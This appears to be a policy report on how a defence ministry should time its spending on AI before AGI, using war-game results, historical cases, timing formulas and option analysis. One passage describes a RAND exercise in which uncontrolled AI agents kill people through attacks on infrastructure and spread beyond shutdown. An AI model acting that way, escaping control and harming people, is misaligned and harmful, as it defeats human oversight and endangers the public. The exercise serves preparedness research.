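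The last problem Mitre and Predd raise is instability, since a race for AGI could lead to war. Spending is less likely to help with this problem than with the others, and it may do harm. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have progressed, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. A ministry could fund better intelligence on rivals' progress, which would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps without speeding up the race.

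Mitre warns in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that easing one of the five problems can make another worse. For instance, a crash programme to build a wonder weapon first might convince an adversary that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Backup communications and independent testing seem much less likely to provoke anyone.

### What officials lacked in exercises

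RAND has explored several of these dangers in its Day After AGI exercises. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing senior members of the US government in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A subject-matter expert briefs them, and a facilitator leads the discussion and asks for their advice to the president. A second briefing then introduces a new development, usually one that worsens the crisis.

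*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, the participants have to consider contradictory responses. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and mobilise around Taiwan, but a rogue AI would require close cooperation with China to lock down networks. A week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

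Participants therefore wanted a quick way to analyse AI systems and find out who was behind an attack. They also wanted secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. They didn't know which systems were most exposed, or whether the government could shut down the dangerous ones without shutting down everything. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely.

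Officials lacked similar capabilities in other exercises. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran a scenario six times in which China started a $200 billion AGI programme and an American company said it had already reached AGI. Participants had to judge whether such claims were true. Their RAND colleague Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that emerged across the runs. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 people on an AI-designed virus, and found that the most important needs were biological surveillance and early warning.

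European officials had much the same difficulties. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals using a model from a developer their own government had funded. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks because they couldn't test the model themselves. They also had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

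These results support investing ahead, but mostly in knowledge, plans and backups. These cost little compared with weapon programmes, and a government can't create most of them during a crisis. The exercises don't show how likely the crises are, since the organisers chose them, and participants didn't have to weigh what they wanted against other uses of the money. In the rogue-AI exercise, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts.

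### Whether the first country to reach AGI would win

How much a country loses by investing late depends heavily on whether an early lead lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) reports two broad outcomes from simulations of competition between a leader and a follower. In one, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In the other, the lead compounds, because wider use of the AI produces data that improve it, or because profits pay for infrastructure that the follower can't match. A country can become dominant in this way even if its AI never learns to improve itself.

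When a lead compounds, the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. This is the best argument for paying a high price to be early. But the finding comes from a simulation of economies rather than armed forces, and it depends on the simulation's assumptions.

Horowitz and Joshi are sceptical that AGI would bring a single decisive moment. Horowitz told Schneider that people keep changing what counts as AI, and that in 15 years they may still be arguing about whether AGI has arrived. Joshi divides military AI into intelligence analysis, autonomy and help with decisions. A country could lead in one and lag in another. If AI is a general-purpose technology, as both think, its military value will come from many separate improvements, each of which an armed force has to adopt.

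Their view allows for sudden advantages. Horowitz accepted that an AI like 10,000 tireless Einsteins would lead to many breakthroughs, possibly including ocean sensors that help counter submarines. But he said it is hard to know which breakthroughs will come and when, which favours general preparation over a bet on one weapon. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things, such as cybersecurity. Horowitz doubts that cyber weapons work like magic, however, because important networks are well defended and Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, was very hard to carry out.

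Even if being first does bring a lasting advantage, a defence budget has little influence over who is first, because companies spend far more on frontier AI than any ministry does. A ministry has more control over how much harm a rival's lead would do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose concentrating on limiting that harm by making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A planner can adopt this strategy without knowing whether Horowitz is right.

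### The costs of being early and late

Sarma and colleagues consider both sides of the claim that preparing too late for transformative AI is worse than preparing too early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, they may face dangerous systems without safeguards, chaotic regulation and rivals who prepared better. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testers, technical staff and monitoring, which would have been useful anyway.

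The drawbacks of acting early are easier to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go towards present ones. Badly designed rules can burden small companies and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued because of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the argument from asymmetry can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because its supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

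This objection is strong because the same reasoning would support unlimited spending on pandemics, nuclear accidents or a war over Taiwan, so a ministry can't use it to decide how to divide its money between them. The case for a programme depends on how much of the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is £10 billion. A £1 billion programme is worth its cost only if it cuts that chance by at least a tenth, to 0.9 per cent or less. Advocates therefore need to explain what the programme would do about the catastrophe, not only describe the catastrophe in detail.

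The asymmetry also varies with the purchase. A team that tests AI models stays useful if AGI comes late, provided the ministry keeps its skills up to date, while a warehouse of AI chips loses much of its value within a few years. And if AGI came in 2029, a twelve-year programme begun now would finish too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest timelines many preparations would not mature in time, and recommend prioritising those a government can carry out quickly.

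One way to resolve the dispute over timing is to look for actions that are valuable whenever advanced AI arrives. This works well for testing and technical expertise. It helps less with a fighter or a submarine, where the ministry may have to choose between designs that suit different futures.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed forces to draw up their budgets on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, decided that the government should renew this rule every year, according to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. The assumed war therefore always stayed ten years away. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japanese attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai and repeated complaints from the chiefs of staff.

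The rule was a fairly good forecast. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the rule's assumption was correct for the first ten years it was in force and wrong only for the last two and a half. But building warships takes specialised factories and skilled workers, which firms had little reason to keep without orders. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* describes major deficiencies and gaps in capacity by the early 1930s.

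More money didn't quickly repair the damage. Spending on the armed services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39. Yet *Planning and Profits* (2018), a history of British naval arms manufacture, reports that shortages of skills and plant were holding up rearmament by 1937. Large guns and armour plate were severe bottlenecks.

Historians disagree about how much of this the rule caused. Ferris (1987), in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924*, challenged the belief that the rule had let the Treasury cut military budgets almost at will, finding that it had little effect before 1924 and took on its familiar character only over the next two years. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, argues that it had minimal impact even though Churchill was demanding cuts. Unadjusted spending figures can also mislead, because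 prices were falling. Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, cites a 1934 observation by the journalist H. N. Brailsford that Britain was spending more on defence in real terms in the early 1930s than in the late 1920s.

Other decisions contributed to the delay. Naval treaties limited the building of warships, and after 1932 chancellors continued to resist the services' requests, sometimes arguing that industry couldn't meet them. The government didn't plan for a land war in Europe until the spring of 1939. It had seven and a half years between dropping the rule and going to war, but moved slowly for the first few.

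In a briefing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, Marlow (2024) uses the rule to argue that Britain should speed up its military AI. Marlow treats the harm as settled and says that the rule made war more likely by weakening deterrence. The historians' work supports a narrower lesson, which is that a predicted date can be roughly right and still be a bad basis for a budget if rebuilding takes longer than the warning period.

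The comparison with AI is also limited because armour plate had few civilian buyers. The industry depended on naval orders, whereas AI companies will keep improving their models whether or not a ministry buys them. The danger of decay is greatest for things that only governments want, such as secret data centres and testers with security clearance. A ministry that expected AGI in 2050 might disband its testing team in 2030 and plan to start another in 2045. If the new team took ten years to become competent, it would be ready five years late even though the ministry's forecast was right.

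## Calculating when to start spending

To have its testing team ready on time, that ministry would need to start ten years before AGI arrives. Nobody knows when that will be, so a planner has to pick a date to be ready by, and that date will almost certainly be too early or too late. The best date depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

### A formula for the readiness date

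A simple model needs these inputs:

- *T* is the date when the advanced AI that matters for a particular purchase arrives. Forecasts supply *F*(*t*), the probability that it will have arrived by date *t*.
- *R* is the date when the force is ready for it, and *L* is the lead time, so work starts at *R* − *L*.
- *a* is the cost of each year of being ready before the AI arrives, such as salaries for people with little to do and the falling value of their equipment.
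- *b* is the cost of each year in which the AI exists and the force isn't ready.

The expected cost of choosing the date *R* is

*C*(*R*) = *a* × E[max(*T* − *R*, 0)] + *b* × E[max(*R* − *T*, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability. The first term covers the years of being early and the second the years of being late.

Now suppose the ministry postpones readiness by a short time. If the AI hasn't arrived by then, which has a probability of 1 − *F*(*R*), the ministry saves money at the rate *a*. If the AI has arrived, which has a probability of *F*(*R*), the ministry loses at the rate *b*. Postponing is worthwhile as long as *a*(1 − *F*(*R*)) is greater than *bF*(*R*), so the expected cost is lowest where the two are equal:

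*F*(*R*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A newspaper seller deciding how many copies to stock faces the same problem, but weighs unsold copies against missed sales rather than years late against years early.

Suppose a forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2038, and being ready a year late causes four times the loss of being ready a year early. Then *a*/(*a* + *b*) is one fifth, and the force should be ready by 2031. At that point, a further year's delay has an 80 per cent chance of saving *a* and a 20 per cent chance of losing 4*a*, so the expected saving equals the expected loss. Work with a six-year lead time should therefore have begun in 2025, while work with a two-year lead time can begin in 2029.

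A ministry that has missed its start date should begin at once, because in this model the expected cost rises the longer readiness is delayed past the best date. If it began the six-year project in January 2027, it would be ready in 2033. By then the chance of arrival would be nearly 30 per cent, assuming the chance rises evenly between the two forecast dates.

A planner who aims for the median date, 2038 here, treats a year of being late as no worse than a year of being early. Few defence officials would agree with that. To use the formula, they only need to decide how many years of idle readiness they would accept to avoid one year of being unready. They don't need to put a price on national security, because only the ratio of *b* to *a* matters.

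The answer will differ between purchases. Computer hardware ages fast, so keeping it ready is expensive. If its falling value made *a* equal to *b*, the target date for readiness would move from 2031 to 2038. If being a year early cost four times as much as being a year late, the ministry should wait until the chance of arrival reached 80 per cent. On the expert forecasts adjusted earlier, that might never happen, in which case the ministry would do better to buy the hardware after the AI had arrived.

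The table applies the formula to the illustrative forecast and to those adjusted expert forecasts.

| Forecast | Cost of a late year | Ready by | Start with a 12-year lead time | Start with a 6-year lead time | Start with a 2-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | four times an early year | 2031 | 2019 | 2025 | 2029 |
| Illustrative | same as an early year | 2038 | 2026 | 2032 | 2036 |
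| Adjusted expert | four times an early year | 2039 | 2027 | 2033 | 2037 |
| Adjusted expert | same as an early year | about 2057 | about 2045 | about 2051 | about 2055 |

Even if AGI arrives as late as the experts forecast, which is fairly late, a twelve-year programme would have to start in 2027 if being late is four times as bad as being early. So a planner can doubt that AGI is near and still have good reason to start a long programme now.

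### What adoption data add

A three-year error in either the lead time or the forecast arrival date moves the start date by three years. Adoption data help planners estimate the lead time because they show how long earlier tools took to get from a decision to regular use, but they are of very little use for predicting when a company will build advanced AI.

Low adoption can therefore be a reason to start earlier. Suppose a planner assumes a two-year lead time, and records then show that units need six years to use new AI tools well. In the example, the start date moves from 2029 to 2025. An adoption-led planner looking at the same records might cut the AI budget because hardly anyone is using the tools.

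Early money should go on absorptive capacity, since buying more tools doesn't make units quicker at using them. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, includes this in a model of how companies should time AI purchases. The yearly gain from using AI is *A* × *k* × *m*, where *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the organisation's own ability to use AI and *m* is the quality of the AI on the market. Waiting for better models raises *m* but not *k*. Where *k* is the constraint, subsidies for access to models may therefore achieve little, while training, shared testing and common standards may achieve more. The model is theoretical and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, but this part of the model fits the military evidence.

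Adoption may be low because the tools are poor or because units are sensibly waiting for better ones, so it doesn't always mean a long lead time. Tewari points out that a firm with many disconnected pilots may be failing to commit or building useful skills, and that a firm with a large AI system may be ahead or locked into a design that will soon be out of date. A ministry can't distinguish these cases by counting users. It would learn more by recording when each tool was requested, funded, approved for security and first used, and when a unit first did measurably better with it in an exercise.

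Records of how long past projects took are also a better guide to *L* than official plans, because military projects often overrun. *Real Options in Military System Acquisition* (Angelis, Ford and Dillard, 2013) describes how the US Army planned to finish full-scale development of the Javelin anti-tank missile in 36 months, then had to extend it to 54. A six-year AI project that overran by the same proportion would take nine years, so it would have had to start in 2022 to be ready by 2031. One missile project is too little evidence for a general rule about AI, but a planner who uses the official schedule as *L* will probably start too late.

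The formula also works when the lead time is uncertain. The latest date the ministry could start and still be ready on time is *T* − *L*, so it should start when the probability that this date has already passed reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). With the costs in the example, that is when there is a 20 per cent chance that it is already too late. Past records may overstate *L* if AI speeds up its own adoption, so a planner can include shorter lead times in the range.

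If the threat begins only when an adversary's forces can use advanced AI in war, then their adoption lag is part of *T*, the time until the threat begins. Evidence that the adversary adopts slowly is therefore a reason to expect the threat later, but slow adoption by one's own forces is a reason to start spending sooner.

### Committing, waiting or running a pilot

In the calculations so far, the ministry has had to choose a start date and stick to it. In practice, it can do some of the work, see how AI develops and then decide whether to do the rest. Economists call the right to go ahead later, without an obligation to do so, a real option, by analogy with financial options that let investors buy shares at an agreed price.

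In an illustrative case, committing to a full programme now costs 10 whether advanced AI arrives early or late. Waiting costs nothing if it arrives late, but 35 if it arrives early, because the ministry must then catch up in a hurry while its forces are exposed. A pilot costs 2 now and 15 more if AI arrives early. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the expected costs are 10 for committing, 35*p* for waiting and 2 + 15*p* for the pilot.

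| Chance of early arrival | Commit now | Wait | Pilot | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.75 | 2.75 | Wait |
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Wait or pilot |
| 30% | 10 | 10.5 | 6.5 | Pilot |
| 53% | 10 | 18.7 | 10 | Commit or pilot |
| 70% | 10 | 24.5 | 12.5 | Commit |

The pilot is cheapest when the chance of advanced AI arriving is between 10 and about 53 per cent. Without the pilot, the ministry would have to switch from waiting to committing at about 29 per cent, so planners who put the chance at 25 and 35 per cent would disagree about what to do. With the pilot available, both would choose it and wouldn't need to agree on the forecast.

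All this depends on the pilot making the ministry much better at catching up. In the example, the pilot cuts the later cost of an early arrival from 35 to 15. If that cost stayed at 28 or above, the pilot would not be the cheapest choice at any probability. A demonstration that leaves the ministry's data and staff as they were would probably not lower the cost enough.

Tewari likewise holds that a pilot is better than waiting only if it costs less than the value it is expected to add to the later decision. Pilots should therefore answer questions that will still matter when the model changes, such as whether staff can get the data lawfully and reliably, how to measure the quality of the output, and which cases need human judgement. The organisation should also decide beforehand which results would lead it to expand or stop the project, because otherwise the pilot may go on costing money indefinitely.

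Committing early is less risky if the ministry can upgrade the system cheaply. In Tewari's model, AI improves from its present quality *m*₀ to an unknown future quality *M*, and a system installed today ends up with a quality of *m*₀ + *ρ*(*M* − *m*₀), where *ρ* is the share of the improvement it can absorb without a costly rebuild. In one numerical example, AI's quality is expected to rise from 1 to 1.8. With *ρ* at 0.2, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. Deployment becomes the best choice when *ρ* exceeds about 0.48, and it is worth 0.358 when *ρ* is 0.8. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two ministries with identical forecasts could be right to make opposite choices if only one can swap models easily.

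A forecast of faster AI progress can be a reason to delay. If a system bought today would benefit little from later improvements, the forecast raises the value of buying later more than it raises the value of buying now. Greater uncertainty about how good AI will become also favours waiting or running pilots over deployment, because an organisation that hasn't committed can decline to buy if AI disappoints.

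This seems to conflict with the readiness formula, in which greater uncertainty usually brings the start date forward, because it raises the chance of a very early arrival and being late causes large losses. The results differ because the formula assumes that preparation will suit whatever AI arrives, while Tewari's main model leaves out rivals, so a company that waits loses some profit but isn't attacked. A ministry has rivals, and its preparations may not suit the AI that arrives. It therefore has reason to start early on work that will stay useful if the AI model changes, and to put off purchases that won't.

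The Javelin missile shows how an armed force can buy a real option. In August 1986 the US Army was considering three ways to guide it: a laser beam, a fibre-optic cable and an infrared seeker. The Army paid three competing teams $30 million each to develop and demonstrate these methods, which gave it the right, but not the obligation, to buy the best one. Angelis and colleagues assign the methods notional chances of success of 60, 50 and 40 per cent. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one method would succeed was 88 per cent.

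Their own valuation is less convincing. They value the option to stop the laser project at $92 million, slightly more than the $90 million the Army spent on all three trials. That figure is the 40 per cent chance of failure multiplied by the $230 million it would cost to buy the missiles and fix the technology. It leaves out the Army's loss from ending up without a new missile, so the option looks more valuable the more likely the technology is to fail. They acknowledge that the benefits of weapons aren't measured in dollars, which makes ordinary methods of valuing options hard to use.

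The trials also left a lot of risk unresolved. The Army's cost-effectiveness analysis favoured the laser, but its selection board chose the infrared seeker because it let the soldier fire and immediately take cover. The seeker's technology was still immature, and the estimated cost of full-scale development rose from $298 million to $443 million. The Javelin eventually became a very successful weapon. A ministry running AI pilots should expect problems to appear even after a pilot succeeds, and keep money and time in reserve for them.

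### Where the model breaks down

The formula needs a probability for each date, and the forecasts that supply these probabilities are unreliable. The costs are uncertain too. If being a year late costs only twice as much as being a year early, instead of four times, the readiness date in the example moves from 2031 to about 2034. Officials may also lose sight of how unreliable the inputs are. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) uses Herbert Simon's term "uncertainty absorption" for the way doubts get lost as information rises through an organisation. The analysts know which sources are weak, but their leaders receive a summary. A minister who reads "20 per cent by 2031" may mistake the forecast for a measurement.

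A more detailed model doesn't solve this. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models spending by philanthropists who fund AI safety. It accounts for interest on unspent money, diminishing returns, research that loses its relevance and a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives. The best spending rate ranged from about 5 to 35 per cent of the funders' capital a year, depending mainly on when AGI was expected and how hard it was to make safe. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeded 5 per cent a year, even when AGI was expected soon. The choice of model can evidently matter as much as the choice of forecast.

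Those models are about charitable money rather than defence budgets, but two of their results are relevant here. Cook and Corlouer found, to their surprise, that the possibility of a late warning raised the best rate of spending beforehand. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that a good warning system lets it spend less on preparation. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimated what a funder gains by correcting a badly wrong forecast. A funder who was nearly certain of a medium timeline and switched to a short one gained 40 per cent, and one who made the opposite switch gained 20 per cent. Small changes in confidence made little difference. If the same is true of defence, a ministry should worry much more about being wrong by decades, especially by expecting advanced AI too late, than about whether the chance of its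 arrival by a given date is 25 or 30 per cent.

Another weakness is that the calculation treats each late year as equally harmful. Some losses happen all at once, as when a surprise cyberattack disables a country's command networks. Suppose that being unready when AI arrives causes a single loss *K*, however late the force is. Postponing readiness by a year then saves *a* if AI doesn't arrive that year, and causes the loss *K* if it does. The force should be ready once the yearly chance of arrival, given that AI hasn't yet arrived, exceeds roughly *a*/*K*. In the illustrative forecast, that chance averages about 6.5 per cent a year between 2031 and 2038. A loss greater than the cost of about 15 years of early readiness would therefore justify being ready throughout that period.

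If *K* is large enough, the ministry should be ready immediately under this rule, almost regardless of the forecast. The argument from asymmetry has the same problem. The ministry could avoid it by setting a limit on the chance of being late, such as 5 per cent, instead of using expected cost. It would then compare the cost of meeting that limit with the cost of reducing other dangers to the same level.

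The model also assumes that a ministry's preparations don't affect when AI arrives. But an adversary who learns that the ministry will be ready by 2031 may try to have its own weapon working by 2029. Or it may conclude that an attack would fail and give up, which would make being ready early worth more than the formula suggests. Tewari allows for competition by subtracting a penalty from the value of waiting and of running a pilot. In the earlier pilot example, suppose a rival's head start adds 10 to the cost of waiting or running a pilot if AI arrives early. At a 30 per cent chance of early arrival, the pilot's expected cost rises from 6.5 to 9.5, only slightly less than the cost of committing.

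Finally, spending can change *T* itself. If a ministry's purchases brought the whole forecast forward by a year, the 20 per cent point would fall in 2030, and a force preparing for 2031 would be a year late under its own rule. Spending more to catch up could bring the date forward again. The effect is probably small for most ministries, because companies already invest so much, and close to zero for money spent on training or testing. It could be large for a national programme to build AGI, so a government considering one shouldn't use a formula that treats the arrival date as fixed.

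### Comparing plans without an agreed probability

Many of these problems arise because the formula needs a single set of probabilities that everybody accepts. The arrival of advanced AI is a good example of what RAND researchers call "deep uncertainty", a situation in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

Robust decision-making is a method for such situations. Analysts take several plans, test each one against a very large number of possible futures and look for plans that do reasonably well in most of them. The aim, as Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains, is to use computing to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, divide the method into four steps:

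1. Decision-makers and analysts agree on the plans to compare, the uncertainties that matter and how to measure success.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. They look for what the failures have in common. They might find, for instance, that a plan to wait fails mostly when AI arrives before 2032 and the lead time is over five years.
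4. They show decision-makers what each plan gains and gives up, and the group often goes back to improve the plans.

One common measure is regret, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. A planner can use regret to analyse the pilot example without assigning probabilities.

| Plan | Cost if AI is early | Regret | Cost if AI is late | Regret | Largest regret |
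|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Pilot | 17 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The pilot has the smallest worst-case regret, so a planner who refused to give any probability could still choose it.

RAND has tried the full method on a defence budget. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) asked which mix of air-launched weapons the Pentagon should buy. Their computer model assigned weapons to targets fast enough to test each mix against many thousands of possible twenty-year series of campaigns. How well a plan held up depended on both its weapons and its rules for replacing them after each campaign. The same may well be true of an AI budget. Two ministries that spend the same amount this year could get very different results if only one has decided how it will respond when a much better model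 comes out.

The munitions study was a proof of concept, though, and AI is harder to model. Analysts know roughly how many bombs it takes to destroy a bridge, but nobody has a reliable model of how AGI would change a war. Air Force participants at a RAND workshop said they lacked suitable models and doubted the accuracy of those that existed. They also questioned whether the Air Force had enough people with the right skills. Leftwich and colleagues recommended starting with a mostly qualitative study of a single investment decision, which they thought would take 8 to 12 months.

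Planners who avoid explicit probabilities still have to judge what is likely, because somebody has to choose the futures, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a planner adds a third future to the example, in which AI arrives early but in a form that makes the committed equipment useless. Committing then costs 45, because the ministry pays the 10 and suffers the 35 anyway. The pilot costs 17 if its lessons still apply, so the largest regret from committing rises from 10 to 28, and committing becomes a worse choice than waiting. An official who disliked a programme could probably find a future in which it looked terrible. The method makes such choices visible, so others can challenge them, but the minister still has to decide which futures deserve the most attention.

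Capabilities-based planning is an older and looser approach. Planners ask what the armed forces must be able to do across a wide range of circumstances, then choose between ways of doing it within a limited budget. The Pentagon officially adopted the approach in 2001, when it could no longer plan mainly around one enemy as it had during the Cold War. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* set out how the department's analysts could support it. According to the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), the main fault in earlier planning was that it relied on single scenarios, not that it focused on particular threats.

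Planners can ask whether their forces could perform specific tasks, rather than when AGI will arrive. For example, they might ask whether a headquarters could keep working for a week under continuous attack by AI agents, or whether a navy could protect its submarines if sensors became ten times more sensitive. They can then test today's forces on these tasks and see how far short those forces fall. The results remain useful if AGI arrives late, or if less general AI is enough to do the damage.

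The approach is much weaker on timing. It can show that a force needs a backup command network, but not whether to pay for it in 2027 or 2032, so planners still need something like the readiness formula. Costs are also hard to assign when one purchase serves many tasks. A secure data centre that supports targeting, logistics and intelligence might look too expensive for any one of them alone. Davis, Shaver and Beck (2008), in *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense*, raised the same concern about bombers and space-based radars, and called for analysis that covers several capability areas together.

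Military bureaucracy can also lead planners to ignore the uncertainty that these methods are meant to account for. Popper describes how the armed services and Pentagon offices negotiated an approved set of planning scenarios. The process was so slow and contentious that nobody wanted to reopen it afterwards, so any uncertainty missing from the approved set was ignored. The services also had reason to resist a new scenario that might make their own programmes look bad. For AI, this could mean that budgets are based for years on what models could do when the negotiations began. A ministry could reduce this risk by agreeing on an expiry date for the AI assumptions in its scenarios before the services know which programmes a revision would hurt.

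## What to fund now, what to prepare and what to leave until later

When a ministry revises its assumptions about AI, it can redirect only the money it hasn't yet committed, so planners need to know beforehand which purchases depend on when advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues divide policies into robust and timeline-contingent ones. Robust policies are worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a very different technology. For governments, Sarma and colleagues list deep technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only if AI arrives within a certain period, such as introducing strict safety rules immediately if it is expected early, or waiting to see how it affects jobs if it is expected later. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for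 the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal national strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps, an idea similar to robust policies.

This division is harder to apply to a defence budget, because one budget line often contains both kinds of spending. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in computing continuously, whatever the timeline, because it takes a long time to buy and build. But a data centre's chips lose much of their value within a few years, while the building and its grid connection last for decades. A ministry could therefore build the site under almost any forecast and buy most of the chips later.

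Projects that take years to build, age slowly and would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives are worth starting now. Purchases can wait if they are quick to make and would soon be out of date. Some equipment takes a long time to obtain but may turn out to be the wrong kind, so a ministry can pay for an option to buy it later. The lead times below are rough estimates from the cases described earlier.

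| Spending line | Lead time | How fast it ages | Value if advanced AI comes late | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and networks | 2–5 years | Slowly, with upkeep | High | Fund now |
| Testing and evaluation | 2–4 years | Tests fast, skills slowly | High | Fund now |
| Technical staff | 3–5 years | Moderately | High | Fund now |
| Cyber defence | Months for software, years for backup networks | Software fast, networks slowly | High | Fund now |
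| Access contracts with several AI suppliers | Up to 18 months, including security approval | Models within months | Medium | Fund now, on short terms |
| Secure computing | 2–4 years | Chips within a few years, buildings slowly | Medium | Option: build the site, delay most chips |
| Autonomous weapons in quantity | Months with a working factory, years without | Fast | Medium | Option: build the factory, limit the stock |
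| Crewed platforms | 12 years or more | Hulls over decades, electronics within years | High, unless AI makes them easy to find | Option: order in small batches |
| Bespoke military models | 1–2 years | Within months | Low | Wait |

### Spending to start now

Data and networks come first because every AI tool needs them, from today's chatbots to AGI. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) counts access to data among the things that determine military competitiveness, together with talent, computing and effective governance. The early money should go on recording data and agreeing who may use it, because AI can't recover a sonar recording that nobody saved or give itself permission to read another service's files. Some of the work of cleaning old data can wait, since better AI may soon do it cheaply.

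A ministry needs a permanent testing team because tests become less useful as models improve. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Military testers probably can't keep up with companies in general, because companies have more money and better access to the models. But companies are unlikely to test how a model behaves in a headquarters when communications are jammed and false reports are coming in. Military testers should concentrate on such tasks and take general measurements from national institutes.

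The case for technical staff is similar. A force needs people who can judge what it is buying, and training them takes years. Many will leave for better-paid jobs. AI may also take over some of their work, so hiring thousands of people for narrow tasks such as labelling images would be risky. A smaller group of generalists would stay useful for longer.

Cyber defence is urgent whatever happens with AGI. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that people partly excuse being passive by saying AGI will change everything, even though AI is already changing how well people can attack and defend software. The main worry about spending now is that attackers' AI will improve so quickly that today's defensive software becomes useless. Separate networks, offline backups and practice at working without computers are less likely to become useless,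 so they should get most of the long-term money, and software should be bought on yearly contracts.

Access contracts with several AI suppliers are cheap compared with the other options in the table. Their main benefit is that the ministry finishes security approval and integration for a second model before it needs one. This means paying for a second round of work that may never be useful, and both suppliers may fail at once if they rent from the same cloud provider. A ministry can check whether its backup model works by regularly sending it some real tasks.

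### Spending to prepare or put off

Buying all the chips for a secure data centre early would be expensive. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, a stock left idle for three years will lose about two thirds of its value. But if a ministry waits until advanced AI arrives, everyone may want chips at once and it may get none. The Pentagon is already short of computing power, so it should buy enough for present work and arrange the right to obtain more later.

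Autonomous weapons would be useful in a war next year, as Ukraine has shown, but a large stock can become obsolete when the enemy changes its jamming. A ministry should therefore buy enough to train its units and fight the first weeks of a war, and pay for a factory that can make the latest version quickly. This plan fails if the war ends before production increases, so planners who expect a short war need a larger stock.

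Crewed ships and aircraft are the hardest purchases to time. They take a long time to deliver, and old ships wear out regardless of AI. Both favour ordering now. But new ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, so a mistake is very costly. Ordering in small batches lets a navy stop if detection improves, but it raises the price and leaves shipyards unsure of their next order, which contributed to the problems with British naval rearmament in the 1930s.

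Suppose a navy can buy five submarines under a single contract for 2 each, or 10 in total. A contract for three, with an option on two more, costs a tenth more per boat. All five would then cost 11, but a navy that stopped at three would pay only 6.6. If a breakthrough in detection would make the last two boats worthless, the flexible contract is cheaper on average when the chance of a breakthrough before the navy must decide whether to buy them is above about 23 per cent. A navy that puts the chance at 6 per cent should commit to all five at the start, unless it can negotiate a much smaller premium.

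A ministry should wait before training a large general-purpose model of its own. If the length of the tasks that commercial models can handle keeps doubling every 129 days, it will grow about nineteenfold during an 18-month project, so the military model will probably be out of date on delivery. The best argument for building one anyway is that companies can refuse to allow some military uses, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic, but for most purposes contracts with several suppliers are a cheaper solution. A ministry needn't wait to train small models that do one job, such as sorting sonar recordings for a navy, because they cost little and learn from secret data that companies don't have.

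### How to buy an option

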